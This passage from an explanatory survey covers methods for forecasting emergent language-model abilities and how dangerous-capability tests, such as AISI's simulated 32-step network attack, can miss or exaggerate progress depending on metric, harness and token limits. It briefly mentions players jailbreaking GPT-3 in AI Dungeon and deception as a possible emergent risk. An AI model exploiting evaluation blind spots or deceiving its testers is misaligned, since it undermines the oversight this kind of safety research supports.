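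The forecasts also did not extend far beyond the models used in the fit. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the largest model used only 2.6 times as much compute as the largest one in the fit. All the success rates in the table are below 7 percent. The experiment is good evidence of steady progress in the flat part of the curve, but it does not cover the steep part for any task.

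Some tasks did not fit the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks that give the model examples of an unusual rule to follow. On a plot of ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln N, the formula gives a straight line. On five of the tasks, the measured curve bent downwards, so success improved faster and faster relative to the formula. On the other three, the smallest models failed even with 100,000 attempts. The group fitted these curves only afterwards and does not claim it can predict them.

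Hu and colleagues used the curves to test whether performance on a task accelerates because the task has several steps. If each step's success rate follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and the slowest one eventually limits progress. The line then bends the other way, so the need for several steps cannot by itself produce the acceleration. The steps would have to improve faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model contains several circuits that can solve the task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. This explanation fits better, but they did not look for the circuits inside the models.

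PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide any small gain in ability.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) developed a method that does cover multiple-choice tasks. They fine-tuned models, which means training finished models further, on examples of the task to be predicted. They found that a model that scores at chance with a few solved examples in its prompt can score above chance after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on more examples makes this possible for weaker models.

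Like Du and colleagues, they assume that the score starts to rise when the pre-training loss L falls below a threshold E:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Fine-tuning moves E to a higher loss. With D examples,

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, the group extends this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

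The test used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved during training. The group fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter copies and checked it against the larger models. The four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences. On all four, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual one.

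Snell and colleagues then removed the more capable copies from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, they could predict the threshold from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first one to cross it. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. They contrast this with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI achieved when predicting abilities that small models already had.

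Their standard for success, an error of at most 0.1 nats, is lenient. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 5.5 times the compute. That formula describes different text, so the factor for OpenLLaMA will differ, and many of the errors were well below the limit. Still, an error of 0.1 nats could be as large as how far ahead the method can predict. On GSM8K, one prediction also failed between two that succeeded, which the group attributes to noise.

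Meta's Llama 2 models solve almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. Even the 70-billion-parameter version solves only 0.16 percent. In a further experiment, the group used fine-tuned versions of the three models to predict that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size.

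It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already has, or speed up a change that more pre-training would have produced. The method could be less reliable for tasks that combine many skills, since a limited set of examples may not teach all of them.

### Comparing many public models

Both of these methods need a series of similar models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used existing models from many developers. Training compute is a poor scale for comparing these models, because some developers train much more capable models than others with the same compute. They therefore derived a scale from the models' scores on standard tests.

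"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, showed that a few weighted combinations of the scores account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together about 97 percent. Within each family, the first combination rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

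The group then related these combinations to the score on a harder task:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁ to S₃ are a model's values on the three combinations, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. If the right-hand side rises from −4 to 2 in steps of 2, the score goes from 2 percent to 12, 50 and then 88 percent. The first two scores are enough to predict the others if the curve has this shape.

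Ruan and colleagues tested it on four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curve to 47 models with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute, because too many of the 47 models were already close to perfect. The predictions were accurate on all four tasks and much better than predictions from training compute.

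Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in "Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. By September they had tested 20, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the formulas still predicted performance well. This is better evidence than most studies offer, since the group could not have adjusted its method to fit models that did not exist yet.

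However, the formulas predict one score from others, and the forecast for Llama 3.1 used that model's own results on MMLU and other standard tests, which Meta could obtain only by training it. A forecast before training requires first predicting those standard scores from compute, which brings back the two-step problem. Some models in the fit must also score at least slightly above chance on the new task. The method is therefore most useful for estimating results on a costly test from cheap ones. For example, the group predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many steps as an agent, using weaker models' results and GPT-4's scores on simpler tests.

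### How often do the fits hold?

Studies that propose a forecasting method usually test it on a few tasks. Lourie and colleagues checked all 46 tasks in Gadre's data and found a smooth relation between loss and score in only 18 of them (39 percent). The other 28 included tasks where scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to tell. Jumps are therefore only one of several reasons a forecast can fail.

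The choice of held-out text also mattered. The group compared models trained on two web-based datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in a conversation. When it measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models. Measuring loss on computer code reversed this order, even though the models and their answers were the same.

Ten of the tasks also had results from a second collection of models, and at least three had different trends there. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's data but improved steadily in the second collection, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second collection, but only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

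The 39 percent figure describes the shape of the curves, not the rate of successful forecasts. A task that shows no trend among these models may show one among larger models. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might solve some of the problems.

Tuning the small models more carefully may improve predictions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings were tried at each size. No scaling law was visible in the loss with 4 or 16 combinations. One was visible with 64, and it was accurate with 256. The paper's authors expect forecasts of task scores to have similar errors, plus additional ones. Limited tuning could explain some of the noise in earlier studies, but the experiment measured loss, so it does not show that better tuning makes task scores predictable.

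More flexible curves are another option. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. But the network needs scores from earlier in training, which contain little information if the model is still guessing.

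### Forecasts registered in advance

Marin, an open project that trains language models, has registered loss forecasts before the results existed. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes Marin's Delphi series, whose largest model has 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ FLOPs. The team's registered forecast came within 0.2 percent of that model's final loss, based on runs with at most 1/300 of the compute. This error is far smaller than the 4 percent MIT EECS considers achievable, perhaps because one team trained every model by the same recipe.

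In 2026 the Marin team preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the finished model's loss was lower than predicted.

Loss can be forecast accurately, but task scores are harder to predict. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) compares forecasts of a Delphi model's GSM8K score. The model was trained with 10²³ FLOPs and solved 25.9 percent of the problems. A standard scaling law fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted about half the true score, 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the error only to 12 points.

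The new method gives small models hints, creating easier versions of the test on which they score above zero. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, so researchers can measure progress before a model solves any problem unaided. With the same models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, hints brought the forecast to within 3 points. Across GSM8K and two harder tests, including models with further training after pre-training, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. The GSM8K forecast extended to a thousand times the compute of the models in the fit, compared with about four times for fine-tuning. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because Snell's group predicted where a score starts to rise, while the hinted law predicted how high it would be.

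## Does the dispute matter for finding dangerous abilities in time?

A developer can test for dangerous abilities only in models that already exist. If an ability is absent from one model and well developed in the next, tests on the first give no warning. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argue that this could happen with language models in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Scaling laws predict a larger model's loss well enough to justify paying for it, but they don't predict which specific abilities it will have. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Their examples of sudden gains, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, are harmless, but they warn that harmful abilities might appear just as suddenly.

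One reported example of an emergent ability is less sudden than it seems. Among programs written by Google models, the share that solved the given problem rose from 6 percent at 68 billion parameters to 13 percent at 138 billion, after very small gains at smaller sizes. The score roughly doubled when the model size doubled, so the logarithmic axis accounts for much of the apparent jump.

Ganguli and colleagues also note that an ability may come as a surprise because nobody looked for it. A smooth metric doesn't help in that case, because nobody is measuring the ability. For example, the developers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, had adapted GPT-3 for their game, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic.

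Wei and colleagues wrote that risks could emerge in the same way that abilities do, and gave inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as possible examples. They added that risks can matter even if they aren't emergent. For example, larger models memorise more of their training data, and larger versions of GPT-3 were more likely to repeat common falsehoods. A developer who watched only for sudden jumps could miss risks that grow steadily.

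### Could developers see a dangerous ability coming?

Rylan Schaeffer, lead author of the paper on metrics, was more optimistic. If skills improve smoothly, a suitable metric should reveal them early. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes him as saying of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

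This assumes that someone picks the right metric and collects enough data before the ability appears. Schaeffer's group rescored GPT-3's arithmetic only after others had reported the jump. His reply is also about skill, but the harm from a task often depends on finishing it. If an attack needs 32 independent steps to succeed, increasing the success rate of each step from 90 to 98 percent raises the chance of finishing from 3 to 52 percent.

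Both arguments can be right. Whether testers get a warning then depends on whether they record progress through the steps or only count finished attacks.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does both in a test called The Last Ones. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compared two Anthropic models over ten runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs.

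If we count only completions, the ability appeared between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the steps, so evaluators had reason to expect that a later model would finish, although they could not tell which one. Completions are also a noisy measure. If both models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about one time in ten.

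But about four-fifths of the increase in the average number of completed steps came from the three runs that finished. Those runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 completed steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. This pattern would make sense if a few hard steps stopped most runs and the remaining steps were easier.

If instead all steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would require a success rate of 95.3 percent per step, and 22 percent of runs would finish. An average of 22 steps would require 97.6 percent, and 46 percent of runs would finish. The actual figures were 0 and 30 percent. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, but hard steps would explain both shortfalls. They would also limit how much warning partial credit gives, because the average could stall for several models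 and then rise quickly once a model got past a hard step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) adds that a stall does not show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or cannot sustain a long plan.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. In 3 of 10 runs, it also finished a second simulation that no model had completed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier reported AISI's result as 2 of 10. With only 10 runs, one more success raises the completion rate by 10 percentage points.

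Tests on another set of simulated networks gave similar results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that current systems complete a substantial fraction of realistic attack tasks but are far from reliable over a whole attack, and that results vary widely from run to run. Partial success can also matter in practice, because a human attacker might complete the steps that the model cannot.

AISI's simulations have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for triggering an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but does not claim that it could attack well-defended ones.

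### A break in the trend?

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long human experts take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above this trend. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or part of a faster trend. In July it described the two models' results as among the largest jumps it had seen.

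Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, disagrees. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that the new models followed long-term trends. He cited an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 percent, and Anthropic reported 93 percent for Mythos Preview.

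That forecast was a success, but it concerned software engineering, not network attacks. The difference between 87 and 93 percent is also larger than it looks, because it means a failure rate of 7 percent rather than 13. Other software results support Meserole better. METR, a research non-profit, runs a similar measure for software tasks, and AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time on that measure only from 4.2 months to 4. Mythos Preview may therefore be close to the trend in software but well above it in cyber tasks.

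AISI's data cannot show how far above, because only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Test scores hide differences between strong models if the test is too easy and progress among weak models if it is too hard.

### How the test setup changes the score

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover.

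The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, which outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best result with the Standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

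ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its own developer's tools. Mixing the two can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent, scored with the Provider Adapter, with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness, which is still very large.

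Schaeffer and colleagues changed the metric by scoring the same answers in two ways, whereas changing the harness changes what the model does. A safety test with a poor harness can therefore miss an ability completely, and rescoring the answers later will not reveal it.

The number of tokens a model may use has a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the usual token limits on five tests for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models could also submit more than one answer, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

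| Test | Usual limit, tokens | Higher limit, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

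The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. At high limits, newer models usually solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A low, fixed limit can therefore hide part of the progress from one generation to the next. On The Last Ones, three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens.

For safety tests, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of token limits and comparing model generations at the same limits. Scores at high limits indicate what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and scores at low limits indicate what someone with few resources could do.

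### Why these records do not settle the original question

The recent results compare models by release date, whereas Wei and colleagues compared them by training compute. Developers mostly do not publish the training compute of their leading models, so outsiders cannot plot Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by compute as the survey did. To test the version of emergence based on pre-training loss, they would need comparable losses for both models.

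Releases can also differ in post-training, the harness and the amount of computation at test time, and any of these could cause a jump without a larger model. For example, the newer of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints finished twice as often as the older one, although both were versions of the same model. AISI notes that large gains do not always require a new release.

For safety, however, it is useful to track abilities over time, because defenders need to know how long they have to prepare. In its July report, AISI found that the best open-weight models had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In internal tests of models from 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Once an open-weight model with an ability is released, its developer can no longer monitor how the ability is used or withdraw it.

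### How often should developers test?

According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the original 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), including in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

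Fourfold steps are short enough to reveal many gradual gains. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, each step doubles the model size. In the earlier example of a ten-token answer, tests at 10, 20, 40 and 80 billion parameters would give exact-match scores of 4, 11, 21 and 33 percent. But if success depends on a hard step or on luck in training, even frequent tests could miss the ability until it is well developed.

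A later version kept the fourfold rule but extended the other interval to six months of accumulated improvements after pre-training. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticises the change as a weakening. AISI's reports on the two Mythos Preview checkpoints appeared about a month apart, so results can change within either interval. But part of that change may be due to chance, and a hurried test with a low token limit could have missed it anyway.

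The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 also allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from set thresholds for dangerous abilities. A test that counts only finished attacks cannot measure that distance. Opus 4.6 would score zero on The Last Ones, the same as a model that failed at the first step. Its average of 16 steps is more informative, although the number of steps left is weak evidence of how hard they are.

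In February 2026, Anthropic reorganised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The current version (2026), in force since 8 July, has separate sections on the scope and timing of these reports and on their external review. Reviewers could better judge how far a model is from a threshold if the reports gave partial scores, the number of runs, the harness and the token limits as well as the final pass rate.
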